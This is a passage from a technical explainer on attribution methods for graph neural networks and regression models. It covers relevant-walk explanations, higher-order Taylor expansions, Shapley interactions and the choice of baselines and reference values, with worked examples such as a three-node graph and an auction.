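| Edges used, apart from self-loops | Walks | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| none | AAA, BBB, CCC | 6 |
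| A–B only | AAB, ABA, ABB, BAA, BAB, BBA | 9 |
| B–C only | BBC, BCB, BCC, CBB, CBC, CCB | 15 |
| both | ABC, CBA | 4 |

Deleting A–B removes 9 + 4 = 13 and deleting B–C removes 15 + 4 = 19, so adding the two effects counts the 4 in the last row twice. With the self-loops always present, the Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 11 for A–B and 17 for B–C. These add up to 28, the fall from deleting both edges, but neither equals the effect of deleting its edge alone.

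Scores for the node features don't reveal the problem at all. Gradient × Input gives A, B and C scores of 5, 14 and 15, which add up to 34. These scores are correct, but they group the walks only by starting point. B gets 14 for the walks that start there, although the walks that pass through B after the first layer contribute 18.

Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, object to scoring the initial node states because such a score may reflect only a node's importance in the first layer, and it doesn't show whether the node matters by itself or through its connections. They treat the graph, which enters the network again at every layer, as the true input.

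### The output as a polynomial in the edges

Schnake and colleagues write each layer as two steps:

$$Z_t = \Lambda H_{t-1}, \qquad H_t = C_t(Z_t)$$

The matrix $\Lambda$ holds the edges and self-loops, $H_t$ holds the node states after layer $t$, and $C_t$ is the part of the layer that works on each node separately, such as a small feed-forward network. With $T$ layers, the computation multiplies by $\Lambda$ a total of $T$ times. In the example, let $x$ be the weight of A–B and $y$ the weight of B–C, and leave the self-loops at 1. The output is then

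$$6 + 6x + 3x^2 + 10y + 5y^2 + 4xy$$

The term $4xy$ is the joint effect. A first derivative can't isolate it, because the derivative with respect to $x$ adds together the contributions of every term that contains $x$.

Gradient × Input on the whole matrix $\Lambda$, self-loops included, counts every walk once for each of its two steps, so its scores sum to 68, twice the output. Integrated Gradients from the zero matrix halves these scores, because scaling the matrix by $\alpha$ scales every gradient by $\alpha$, and the average of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is one half. The scores then sum to 34, with 8 for A–B, 12 for B–C and 14 for the self-loops. Splitting each walk's contribution equally between its two steps satisfies completeness, but one can no longer tell from the 8 how much of it A–B shares with B–C.

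Schnake and colleagues keep the joint terms by using a higher-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function using its higher derivatives as well as its slopes. Their Proposition 1 requires every $C_t$ and the readout to be piecewise linear and positively homogeneous, meaning that multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Sums, means and ReLU layers without biases meet both conditions. A softmax doesn't, so the method has to explain the score before the softmax is applied.

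Under these conditions, scaling the matrix by $s$ scales the output by $s^T$. Near any given graph, the output is a polynomial in which every term multiplies exactly $T$ entries of $\Lambda$. The proof expands the function around the reference point $s\Lambda$ and lets $s$ shrink to zero. Derivatives of order below $T$ still contain entries of the reference point, so they vanish with it. Derivatives of order above $T$ are zero because the polynomial has degree $T$. What remains is an exact sum:

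$$f(\Lambda) = \sum_{\mathcal{B}} R_{\mathcal{B}}, \qquad R_{\mathcal{B}} = \bigg( \prod_{e \in \mathcal{B}} \frac{\lambda_e^{m_e}}{m_e!}\, \frac{\partial^{m_e}}{\partial \lambda_e^{m_e}} \bigg) f(\Lambda)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is a bag of $T$ edges, in which order doesn't matter and edges may repeat. The product runs over its distinct edges, $\lambda_e$ is the weight of edge $e$, and $m_e$ is the number of times $e$ occurs in the bag. Dividing by $m_e!$ corrects for repeated edges. For the bag containing A–B and B–C, the second derivative and the score are both 4. For the bag containing A–B twice, the second derivative is 6, and dividing by 2! gives 3, the joint contribution of ABA and BAB.

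The polynomial holds only locally, because deleting an edge can switch a ReLU on or off and so change the coefficients. In a trained network, the bag scores may therefore predict the effect of a deletion less exactly than they do here. Removing an edge from a GCN also changes several entries of $\Lambda$ through the node degrees, whereas the expansion varies one entry and keeps the others fixed. A GAT is further from the proposition's conditions because its entries of $\Lambda$ depend on the node states.

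### From bags to walks

A bag doesn't record which layer used which edge. If both directions of an edge count as one, the bag of A's self-loop and A–B scores 3 in the example. The walk AAB, where A's feature stays at A for one layer and then crosses to B, contributes 1 of this. The other 2 come from BAA, where B's feature crosses to A first. Each bag's score is the sum of its walks' scores, so the bag scores alone don't determine the walk scores.

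Walks are also easier to compute. Schnake and colleagues give each layer its own copy of $\Lambda$, which makes the output linear in each copy as long as no ReLU switches. The derivative of order $T$ then becomes a chain of $T$ first derivatives, taken from the last layer backwards. For a two-layer walk from J through K to L,

$$R_{KL} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \lambda^{\star}_{KL}}\,\lambda^{\star}_{KL}, \qquad R_{JKL} = \frac{\partial R_{KL}}{\partial \lambda^{\star}_{JK}}\,\lambda^{\star}_{JK}$$

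where the star marks the layer's own copy. For the walk CBA, the first step scores the message from B to A in the second layer, which is B's state of 6. That 6 is a sum of 1, 2 and 3 from the first layer, and C supplied the 3, so the walk scores 3. Schnake and colleagues call this version GNN-GI, for nested Gradient × Input.

With biases, the walk scores no longer sum to the output. Suppose every node in the example subtracts 1 from its state after the first layer. The states become 2, 5 and 4, and the output falls from 34 to 27. The second derivatives haven't changed, so the walk scores still sum to 34. The difference of −7 is the effect of the biases, which no two-step walk includes because they enter after the first layer and cross only one connection on their way to the output.

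GNN-LRP replaces each gradient step with an LRP step. For a GCN the rule is

$$R_{jKL\dots} = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{\lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, w^{\wedge}_{jk}}{\sum_{J}\sum_{j \in J} \lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, w^{\wedge}_{jk}}\; R_{kL\dots}, \qquad w^{\wedge} = w + \gamma \max(0, w)$$

Capital letters stand for nodes and small letters for single neurons within them. The denominator leaves out the bias, so all the relevance reaches the inputs. In the example with biases, the message from B to A is 5 and C supplied half of B's incoming sum of 6, so the walk CBA scores 2.5 instead of 3. The scores of all 17 walks now sum to 27. The effect of the biases is now spread over the walks as a reduction in their scores.

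The parameter $\gamma$ favours positive contributions. If a neuron receives +3 and −2 and outputs 1, then $\gamma = 0$ assigns shares of +3 and −2. With $\gamma = 1$ the positive weight counts double, and the shares become +1.5 and −0.5. Both pairs add up to 1. Schnake and colleagues prefer positive values of $\gamma$ because gradients in deep networks are noisy, and the values they use vary by model and layer. When $\gamma$ is positive, the walk scores are no longer the terms of the polynomial. GNN-LRP has no closed formula and is justified by treating each neuron as its own small Taylor expansion.

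### Too many walks

The three-node example has 17 walks with two layers, 41 with three, 99 with four and 577 with six. A fully connected graph of $M$ nodes has $M^{L+1}$ walks through $L$ layers. The original GNN-LRP needs a separate pass through the network for each walk, though it can skip walks whose partial score is already small.

Readers often want only the total for part of the graph, which doesn't require a list of walks. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) computes the sum of all walks that stay inside a subgraph in one backward pass. A walk's score is a product with one factor per layer, so the sums can move inside the products. The subgraph of A and B has eight walks. Counting routes backwards from the output gives each node 2 routes after one step and 4 after two, so the total is 4 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 12. The amount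 of computation grows linearly with depth. A variant also counts walks that leave the subgraph, but gives them less weight depending on how often they step outside.

Finding the single most relevant walk requires taking a maximum instead of the sum. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, use an algorithm that is also used to find the most likely sequence of hidden states in a Markov chain. At each layer, it keeps only the best continuation for every neuron. To find the next-best walks, it groups the remaining walks by where they first depart from the best one and searches each group.

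Because factors can be negative, the search ranks walks by absolute size and then keeps the positive ones. It is exact for walks between single neurons but only approximate for walks between nodes. The relevance of a node walk is a sum over many neuron walks, and the maximum of such sums can't be found step by step, so the search assumes that the neurons of a node distribute their relevance in similar ways. Xiong and colleagues checked the approximation against a full enumeration where they could, on ten graphs from each of four datasets. It was accurate for $\gamma$ of at least 0.2 and poor for $\gamma = 0$. They have no theoretical guarantee for it.

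Their largest test simulated an epidemic among 1,000 people, 2% of whom were infected at the start. In each of four steps, a carrier infected each contact with probability 0.6. A four-layer GCN learned to predict who would be infected at the end with 82.5% accuracy, compared with 83.1% for a predictor that was given the simulation's rules. The five highest-scoring walks included the true infection chain with a recall of 94%. Two ways of assembling chains from Integrated Gradients scores on edges did clearly worse. The test assumes that the network relies on the real chains, which is plausible given the network's near-optimal accuracy. Finding the top 25 walks took 1.2 seconds, while scoring every walk was estimated to take over $10^{11}$ seconds, or more than 3,000 years.

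The search does not preserve completeness. In the three-node example, the top five walks all start at C and account for only 15 of the 34. The search also drops negative evidence, which Xiong and colleagues acknowledge can be useful.

### Exact totals without a list

*GOAt* (Graph Output Attribution) starts from the same expansion but returns one score per edge. Lu, Mills and colleagues (2024) write the output as a sum of products and divide each product equally among its variable factors. They reason that each factor is equally necessary because the product is zero if any factor is zero. A term equal to 10 that depends on three edges gives each of them 10/3. An edge that occurs twice in a product gets two shares. In the three-node example, A–B gets 8 and B–C gets 12, the same scores as with Integrated Gradients.

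The two methods differ once the network has activation functions. Lu and colleagues represent each ReLU by the ratio of its output to its input and include this ratio as another factor in the product. For a GCN with three graph layers and a two-layer classifier, a typical product has eight variable factors: three edge entries, one node feature and four of these ratios. Half of the product's value therefore goes first to the ratios. GOAt then divides each ratio's share equally among the nonzero features of the node concerned and the edges that can affect that node, so an edge that pushed a neuron towards switching off gets as much of the share as an edge that switched it on.

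To handle biases, GOAt subtracts what the neurons contribute when the input is zero, and the scores add up to the difference between the outputs with and without the input. It needs no training, but someone has to derive the formulas by hand for each architecture. The argument for equal shares assumes many nodes, although Lu and colleagues report good results without that condition. The final edge scores no longer show which edges acted together.

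Integrated Gradients has a different accuracy problem, because software replaces its integral with a finite sum. On the edge matrix of the example, averaging the slopes at $\alpha = 0.1, 0.2, \dots, 1$ gives scores that sum to 37.4 instead of 34. A single slope at $\alpha = 0.5$ gives exactly 34, because the slopes increase linearly with $\alpha$.

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, extend this to deeper networks by changing the network. The Aumann–Shapley value is the continuous counterpart of the Shapley value, and Integrated Gradients computes it along a straight line. Their framework, APEX, uses a GIN in which the activation $z + \theta z^2$, with a learned $\theta$, replaces the ReLU, and a learned scaling replaces the usual normalisation. Each layer can at most double the degree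 of the polynomial, so after $L$ layers the output has degree at most $2^L$ in the node features, and its slope along the line has degree at most $2^L - 1$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard rule of numerical integration, integrates such a polynomial exactly from $2^{L-1}$ points. Four layers need eight points, compared with the 20 to 300 evaluations that Integrated Gradients normally takes.

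The new network's accuracy was within one percentage point of an ordinary GIN's on all five benchmarks, slightly higher on one and lower on four, although it trained for two to eight times as many epochs on three of them. The method can't explain an existing network with ReLUs, batch normalisation or attention, and it explains only the score before the softmax. It also attributes the score to node features and keeps the edges fixed. Applied to the three-node example, it would return the same exact values as before, 5, 14 and 15, and give no information about the missing 4.

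### Measuring joint effects by deletion

The 4 can also be computed without looking inside the network. In *Towards Symbolic XAI*, Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024) score the logical statement "I and J" by adding the separate effects of I and J and subtracting their combined effect. For the two edges this gives 13 + 19 − 28 = 4. The statement "A–B and not B–C" scores 9, the total for the walks that use A–B alone.

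With more than two parts, the same arithmetic gives a separate joint effect for every possible group, and the number of groups doubles with each added part. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of groups to consider when the parts are nodes. If the pooling and the output layer are linear, a group can have a joint effect only if it fits inside the $L$-step neighbourhood of some node. For a molecule with 30 atoms, the method needs 7,693 model evaluations instead of about a billion, but this reduction does not work with a nonlinear readout.

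They remove a node by replacing its features with an average and leave the edges in place. On the three-node example, this would find no joint effects, because the network only adds up features. Whether an interaction exists therefore depends on what one removes.

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, avoid scoring combinations of edges by grouping the edges first. They give the example of a molecule's nitro group, whose bonds lose their meaning when scored one at a time. Their method, SeeExplainer, divides the graph into clusters, deletes each cluster as a whole, and keeps those whose effect exceeds the average effect of deleting one edge. It forms the clusters from node degrees and edge density, without using the model, so edges that the model uses together can end up in different clusters. Large clusters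 also pass the threshold more easily, because it is based on single edges.

### Whether a reader can use the walks

Walks are easiest to interpret where a path already means something, as in an infection chain or a phrase. Schnake and colleagues (2020) trained a two-layer GCN to classify the sentiment of sentences, with edges that follow the grammar. In a sentence where "didn't" came before "like", a model that scored words separately counted "like" as positive, but the walks showed that the GCN had combined the words correctly. Averaging walk scores over the whole collection also exposed a fault in the GCN, since the name "lewis" was among the single words that contributed most to a positive prediction.

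Other distinctions between walks are less interesting. The walks AAB and ABB both carry A's feature to B, AAB in the second layer and ABB in the first. Someone studying the network may care about this difference, but someone studying the graph would rather have the total. Schnake and colleagues also applied the method to molecules, where they had to spread one explanation over several pictures, sorted by the number of edges in a walk.

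Walk scores can be summed in whatever groups suit the question. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, define the relevance of any set of neurons as the summed scores of the walks through it, divided by the total for all walks. In the three-node example, B accounts for 14/34, or 41%, of the output at the input layer and 18/34, or 53%, after the first layer. The four-row table above is another such summary, and for most purposes it is more useful than the 17 scores behind it.

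How much detail people can absorb is a separate question. Muschalik and colleagues consider the full list of joint effects hard to interpret and let the user limit the size of the groups, which folds the effects of larger groups into those of smaller ones. Schnake and colleagues (2020) and Xiong and colleagues (2023) evaluated walks by deleting nodes and by recovering known structures, without asking people to use them. *GraphXAIN* (2024) showed explanations of graph networks to 20 machine-learning and data-science practitioners, but it compared subgraphs with written narratives and did not include walks.

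## Explaining a predicted quantity against a reference value

The walk scores in the three-node example add up to 34, the output's distance from zero. If 34 is a price or an energy, the user may want to know why it is not 30, which makes 30 the reference value. Letzgus and colleagues argue that the user should specify this value as part of the question.

### Scores in dollars

Completeness lets the seller of a house read a score as an amount, such as "the garden adds 20,000 dollars". Having the right unit is not enough. Gradient × Input scores are always in dollars, because the method multiplies a slope in dollars per unit of the feature by the feature's value, but its score was zero on the flat part of the one-variable network in the first section.

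Any set of scores can be multiplied by a constant so that it adds up to the right total. Letzgus and colleagues point this out in a footnote and doubt that such scores reflect real contributions. In the investment formula, for example, the slopes are 1.05 and 10. Multiplying both by about 10,407 gives 10,928 and 104,072 dollars, which add up to the predicted 115,000, but removing the second investment would lower the prediction by only 10,000 dollars. Scores are contributions when the rule behind them measures each feature's effect and gives the correct total without rescaling.

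### One prediction, four explanations

Even in a linear model such as the investment formula, the scores depend on the baseline. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, show how much this can matter in a neural network. They trained a small network to predict the global mean temperature from a map of one year's surface temperatures. The maps came from 80 climate simulations, and the target was the average over all of them, so the network had to ignore each simulation's random weather. For one map of the year 2022 it predicted 15.4 °C, which they explained against four baselines:

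| Baseline map | Output at the baseline | Sum of the scores | Where the largest scores lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| all zeros | about 0 °C | 15.4 | most of the globe between 55°S and 55°N |
| average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| the year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 | northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 | much the same regions as for 1850–1880, with negative scores |

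The Himalayas raise the prediction relative to a nineteenth-century baseline, lower it relative to a baseline from the end of the twenty-first century, and contribute little relative to a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients and an approximation of the Shapley value gave almost the same maps when they used the same baseline, so the differences come from the baseline, not the method. Mamalakis and colleagues add that a classifier usually needs only one baseline, an input without any signal, because its output is already a comparison between classes.

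### The auction

Letzgus and colleagues illustrate the reference value with an auction in which the highest bidder wins the item and pays their bid. Two people bid 1,100 and 900, so the output is 1,100.

With a baseline of zero, the Shapley value averages each bidder's contribution over the two orders in which they can be added. If the first bidder is added first, the price rises from 0 to 1,100 and the second bidder adds nothing. If the second bidder is added first, the price rises from 0 to 900 and the first bidder adds 200. The first bidder's share is therefore (1,100 + 200)/2 = 650, and the second's is (0 + 900)/2 = 450.

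Now suppose the seller has a reserve price of 1,000 and keeps the item if nobody bids more. The seller wants to know who is responsible for the gain of 100, which is the output $\max(0, \text{price} - 1{,}000)$. The first bidder alone produces a gain of 100 and the second alone produces none, so their shares are 100 and 0. Both explanations are correct, and they differ because either bidder lifts the price above zero but only the first lifts it above 1,000.

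One could instead train a classifier to predict whether the price exceeds 1,000 and explain its score. Letzgus and colleagues object that many functions share this threshold. For a price $P$, both $\tanh(P - 1{,}000) + 1{,}000$ and $P^2/1{,}000$ exceed 1,000 exactly when $P$ does. At a price of 1,100 their values are 1,001 and 1,210, so the feature scores relative to 1,000 would add up to 1 or 210 instead of 100. The class labels fit these functions equally well. They also put a price of 1,010 in the same class as 5,000.

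### Why subtracting the reference value is not enough

Let $\tilde y$ be the reference value. It seems natural to explain

$$g(x) = f(x) - \tilde y$$

with the usual methods. But the Shapley formula contains only differences between outputs, so the constant cancels and the bidders get 650 and 450 again. Integrated Gradients uses only slopes, which a constant doesn't change.

*Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) proves that subtracting a measured value, which takes the place of the reference value, from the prediction doesn't change the attributions from Integrated Gradients, the Shapley value or LIME, a method that fits a linear model to the outputs near an input and reports its coefficients. For example, when a building uses more or less energy than the model predicts, none of the three methods explains the gap. The paper's alternative searches near the input for the change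 that would make the measured value most likely. It reports a change in each input, such as a few degrees of outside temperature, so it shows what would have to be different but doesn't divide up the gap in units of energy.

LRP needs no baseline input, but subtracting $\tilde y$ from the output changes only the bias of the last layer. All activations stay the same, so LRP divides the output in the same proportions as before. Depending on how the rule treats biases, the scores either stay the same and leave −1,000 unexplained, or are scaled down to a total of 100. In both cases the second bidder still gets a share of the gain.

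The other methods need a new baseline, an input where the output is 1,000. The old baseline doesn't qualify because $g$ is −1,000 there, but many other inputs do. In the auction, any two bids with a maximum of 1,000 will work. With baseline bids of 1,000 and 1,000, or of 1,000 and 0, the Shapley shares are 100 and 0. With baseline bids of 0 and 1,000, they are 150 and −50, because moving the second bid from 1,000 to 900 lowers the price if the first bid is still at 0.

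### Averaging over baselines

Averaging the scores over several baselines makes the result depend less on any one of them. With equal weights on the baselines (1,000, 0) and (0, 1,000), the bidders' scores are 125 and −25. Letzgus and colleagues consider this an improvement but not a complete solution, since the baselines and weights must still be chosen and each added baseline requires more computation.

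The baselines also need outputs near the reference value. Idé and Abe show that averaging Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from the whole data distribution gives scores that add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. The reference value is then the average prediction, even if the user wanted a different one. To explain a prediction's difference from 1,000, the user has to draw baselines only from inputs with an output near 1,000. Idé and Abe also note that users of a purchased model often have no access to its data.

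The output for an average input can differ from the average output, so it can't be used in its place. Suppose the output is the highest bid in an auction, and bids of (1,100, 900) and (900, 1,100) are equally common. The average input is (1,000, 1,000), which has an output of 1,000, although every auction ends at 1,100.

Recent work on baselines is mostly about classifiers. In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and Boscolo Galazzo (2025) think a baseline lies on the decision boundary by definition, so they search there for the best one. *FRInGe* (2026) cites a proposal to define "no information" as maximum uncertainty between the output's classes. A model that returns one number has neither a decision boundary nor a distribution over classes. But once the user chooses a reference value, the inputs with that output form a kind of boundary,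 and one could search along it for a baseline.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) draws its baselines from the straight line between an initial baseline and the input. If the draws are uniform, the scores add up to the prediction minus the average output along the line. For the investment formula that average is 57,500 dollars, so the scores add up to only half of the 115,000. This may not matter for a heatmap, but in regression it means the prediction is explained against a new reference value that nobody chose.

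Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, argue that baselines for physical systems are open to the same objection others have raised to black images, since they may be inputs that never occur. They test the Lorenz system, three equations derived from a model of convection, whose states settle on a butterfly-shaped set. The all-zero state lies off that set. In systems with many variables, the average state usually never occurs either, and even a straight line between two real states can pass through impossible ones. They recommend choosing a baseline that fits the scientific question, such as a climatological average or another forecast, and reporting it with every attribution. They acknowledge that it is still unknown how far impossible states distort attribution scores for realistic Earth system models.

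### Clipping, and slices of the output

The reserve-price calculation kept the zero baseline by clipping the output:

$$g^+(x) = \max\big(0,\, f(x) - \tilde y\big)$$

With no bids, $g^+$ is zero, so the old baseline still works. But the method requires a reference value between zero and the prediction. If the bids are 900 and 800, $g^+$ is zero whichever bids are present, so both bidders score zero, even though the seller wants to know why the price fell 100 short of the reference value.

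Clipping can also add interactions that the model doesn't have. Suppose a model's predicted price is the sum of 1,050 for a plot of land and 50 for the shed on it. If clipping keeps only the amount above 1,000, the land alone gives 50, the shed alone gives 0, and both together give 100. The Shapley shares are then 75 for the land and 25 for the shed, although the shed adds 50 to the predicted price whatever the land is worth. Clipping also makes Integrated Gradients harder to compute accurately, because the slope of the clipped output is zero until the price passes 1,000. In this example, the slope is nonzero only on the last eleventh of the line, where only about two of 20 evaluation points fall.

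Letzgus, Müller and Montavon (2024), in *XpertAI*, cut the whole output into consecutive slices and explain each slice separately. The slices add up to the prediction, and the user selects or weights those that matter. With slices 500 wide, the Shapley shares in the auction are:

| Slice of the price | First bidder | Second bidder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 500 | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 500 |
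| 1,000 to 1,500 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| whole price | 650 | 450 | 1,100 |

The explanation for the reserve price is the third row, and the explanation against zero is the sum of all three rows. In a model of wine ratings, price was by far the most important feature in explaining the whole rating of excellent wines, but it hardly mattered in explaining the top slice of the rating, which separates excellent wines from good ones.

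Someone has to choose the width of the slices, and clipping distorts each one. LRP can't use the slices directly, because they all depend on the same single output and so lead back to the same activations. For LRP, the three researchers replace the last part of the network with a trained substitute that outputs each slice separately.

### Retraining on a band of values

Letzgus and colleagues (2021) had already proposed two ways to make LRP respond to a reference value. In the first, one trains a new network $\hat g$ to reproduce $f(x) - \tilde y$, using only examples whose values lie in a band around the reference:

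$$\min_\theta \sum_n \big(\hat g(x_n;\theta) - g(x_n)\big)^2 \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\tau^- \le g(x_n) \le \tau^+\big]$$

The last factor is 1 inside the band and 0 outside. With $\tilde y = 1{,}000$, $\tau^- = -100$ and $\tau^+ = 300$, training uses only auctions with predicted prices from 900 to 1,300. The new network doesn't have to represent how a price gets from zero to 900, so more of its activations can reflect differences around 1,000. LRP then explains $\hat g$, which outputs a price in dollars, unlike a classifier for price ranges.

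Training can satisfy this objective trivially by lowering the last layer's bias by 1,000 and changing nothing else. To prevent this, Letzgus and colleagues freeze that bias or add a penalty. They also advise training until the error is as low as the original network's, rather than for a fixed number of passes, and widening the band if the network generalises poorly.

The method needs the original training data or something very similar, and each new reference value requires retraining. Its main weakness is that the scores describe the retrained network rather than the original. If the training examples are too narrow, the retrained network may pick up a shortcut that the original doesn't use. It may also lose a shortcut that the original does use, in which case the explanation hides a fault. In an experiment on molecular energies, the original and retrained networks had nearly the same error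 on ordinary molecules, but predicted energy changes of 1.45 and 2.46 electronvolts, respectively, when one bond was stretched.

### Restructuring the last layers

The second proposal keeps the function exactly as it is and rewrites the last two layers, which have to be a ReLU layer and a linear layer. If the linear layer computes $y = \sum_j a_j w_j + b$, one looks for reference activations $\tilde a_j$ such that $\sum_j \tilde a_j w_j = \tilde y$. Then

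$$y - \tilde y = \sum_j (a_j - \tilde a_j)\, w_j + b$$

and the reference value has moved from the bias into the activations. Many choices of $\tilde a$ satisfy the condition. Letzgus and colleagues use "flooding", which sets $\tilde a_j = \max(0, a_j - t)$ with the same $t$ for every neuron and adjusts $t$ until the condition holds. For a positive $t$, what remains of each activation is $\min(a_j, t)$. Large activations, which they take to represent coarse effects, lose most of their value, and activations below $t$ keep all of it.

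A network with three hidden neurons computes the higher of two bids exactly:

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac12 (x_1 + x_2)^+ + \tfrac12 (x_1 - x_2)^+ + \tfrac12 (x_2 - x_1)^+$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ is the ReLU. For bids of 1,100 and 900 the activations are 2,000, 200 and 0. The first neuron supplies 1,000 of the price and the second supplies 100. Flooding with $t = 100$ gives reference activations of 1,900, 100 and 0, which together account for the reserve price: $\tfrac12 \cdot 1{,}900 + \tfrac12 \cdot 100 = 1{,}000$. Both neurons are left with 100, so each now supplies 50 of the gain. The neuron that compares the bids has gone from a small share of the output to half of it.

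LRP has no rule for a ReLU from which one then subtracts a constant. The second step therefore writes each shifted neuron as three ordinary ones:

$$\rho(z) - \tilde a = \rho(z - \tilde a) + \rho(-z) - \rho(\tilde a - z)$$

Here $\rho$ is the ReLU and $z$ is the neuron's input. For $\tilde a = 100$, the right-hand side is 100 + 0 − 0 = 100 when $z = 200$ and 0 + 0 − 50 = −50 when $z = 50$, and both are correct. The constant is now in the biases of the three neurons, and the last hidden layer is three times as wide.

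LRP on this restructured network gives the bidders about 93 and 7 with $\gamma = 2.5$ in the first layer, the setting that Letzgus and colleagues use in their tests. Scaling the original network's LRP scores down to a total of 100 gives 62 and 38, and the clipped Shapley value gives 100 and 0. The restructured network comes much closer to the clipped Shapley value without any training, but it still gives the second bidder a small share of a gain to which that bid contributed nothing. On five small datasets, both remedies also came closer to clipped Shapley values than scaled LRP scores did.

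The assumption that large activations represent coarse effects can fail. A coarse effect may be spread over hundreds of neurons, each with a small activation, and flooding then doesn't remove it. Letzgus and colleagues saw a larger benefit in networks with only 20 hidden neurons. The reference activations also depend on the output weights, so a network with several outputs must be restructured separately for each one. Letzgus and colleagues had to change the flooding formula when the prediction lay below the reference value.

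The bias $b$ can also cause problems. If a network predicts an age of 45 with a bias of 40, its activations contribute only 5. With a reference value of 40, the condition on $\tilde a$ makes the activations account for 5 − 40 = −35 and leaves the bias unexplained. Requiring $\sum_j \tilde a_j w_j = \tilde y - b$ instead makes the scores add up to 45 − 40 = 5.

### Opposite signs

If a prediction equals its reference value, the scores add up to zero. Every feature may be ordinary, or the features' effects may cancel, as when a good location adds 80,000 dollars to a flat's price and its poor condition takes 80,000 away. Only signed scores distinguish the two cases. Scaling existing scores by $(y - \tilde y)/y$ cannot distinguish them because it sets every score to zero.

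Some LRP rules, such as α1β0, which is popular for images, pass on only positive contributions. Higgs and colleagues explain that every LRP rule implies its own reference, defined neuron by neuron. For α1β0, the reference is a state in which inputs with negative contributions keep their values, so they can't receive any score. On their Lorenz network, α1β0 scores had a correlation of 0.68 with Gradient × Input scores, compared with 0.95 for two other LRP rules. They accept α1β0 for extremes such as heavy rain, where the question is what drove the output up.

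Averaging scores over many predictions can hide whether a feature raises or lowers the output, because positive and negative scores cancel. A coarse reference value can hide this too. In a model that estimates age from photographs, the slices of *XpertAI* showed that the mouth area lowered the prediction relative to a reference age of 77, which the standard explanation did not show.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) object in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that cancellation also occurs within the Shapley value of a single feature. Their example is a regression tree with two features, each 0 or 1. If $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1 whatever $x_2$ is. If $x_1 = 0$, the output is 1.5 for $x_2 = 1$ and −0.5 for $x_2 = 0$. They explain the output at (1, 1) and average over the values of absent features, which makes the reference value 0.75.

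When $x_1$ is added first, it raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1. When it is added second, it lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. These effects cancel, so $x_1$ scores 0, although $x_1 = 1$ alone guarantees the output. The other feature scores 0.25, although it makes no difference as long as $x_1 = 1$. Completeness holds, since 0 + 0.25 = 1 − 0.75. The same defect occurs in some continuous functions, so it isn't limited to trees.

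This is partly due to the baseline. Against the single input (0, 1), $x_1$ scores −0.5 and $x_2$ scores 0, so the whole difference is attributed to $x_1$. Against (0, 0), the scores are 0.5 and 1, so $x_2$ again scores higher. Naming the baseline makes clear what the scores measure, but a low score still doesn't prove that a feature is unimportant.

Létoffé and colleagues propose a different game, in which a set of features has value 1 if fixing them keeps the output within a tolerance $\delta$ of the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In regression, the user has to choose $\delta$. In the example, $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. These scores always add up to 1, so they don't have the output's unit. They suit someone who wants to know which features determine a prediction, but they can't divide a predicted price or energy among the features.

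### Graphs of different sizes

For graphs, a fixed reference value may measure little more than size. Suppose a network with a sum readout predicts an energy and every atom contributes 5 units, so that a molecule of 10 atoms has 50 and one of 40 atoms has 200. Against a reference of 100, the scores add up to −50 and +100, and the main message is that one molecule is small and the other large. In their molecular example, Letzgus and colleagues (2021) use the mean energy per atom, $e_0$, taken from molecules that contain only single bonds. For a molecule with $N$ atoms the reference value is then $N e_0$, and with a sum readout

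$$\hat y - N e_0 = \sum_v \big( w^\top h_v^{(L)} - e_0 \big) + b$$

Each atom counts only for what it adds beyond a typical atom. If $e_0$ is 4.5, every atom in both molecules scores 0.5.

A mean readout suits properties that don't grow with graph size, and one fixed reference value then works for all graphs. If every atom state is 5, a 10-atom molecule and a 40-atom molecule both have an output of 5, which is 0.5 above a reference of 4.5. Each atom's share of the 0.5 is 0.05 in the small molecule and 0.0125 in the large one, because a mean readout divides by $N$. It also matters more whether a node is blanked or deleted. Setting one atom state to zero in the small molecule lowers the mean from 5 to 4.5, while deleting the atom leaves the mean at 5. In a sum readout, both changes lower the output by 5.

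### Standardised data

People often standardize inputs and targets before training by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which sets reference values that nobody deliberately chose. If house prices have a mean of $300,000 and a standard deviation of $100,000, a network returns 1.5 for a house worth $450,000. If LRP scores add up to that 1.5, multiplying them by 100,000 makes them add up to $150,000, so they explain the difference from the average price. Letzgus and colleagues advise converting the model back to its original unit before explaining it. The scores are then in dollars, but they still leave out the $300,000, which is now a bias in the last layer.

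Standardising the inputs has a similar effect on methods with a built-in zero baseline. In the original coordinates of the Lorenz system, Gradient × Input compares the input with a state that the system never reaches. After standardisation, it compares the input with the average state, so a variable near its average scores close to zero. Higgs and colleagues find this baseline often sensible but easy to overlook, because the formula is the same in both cases.

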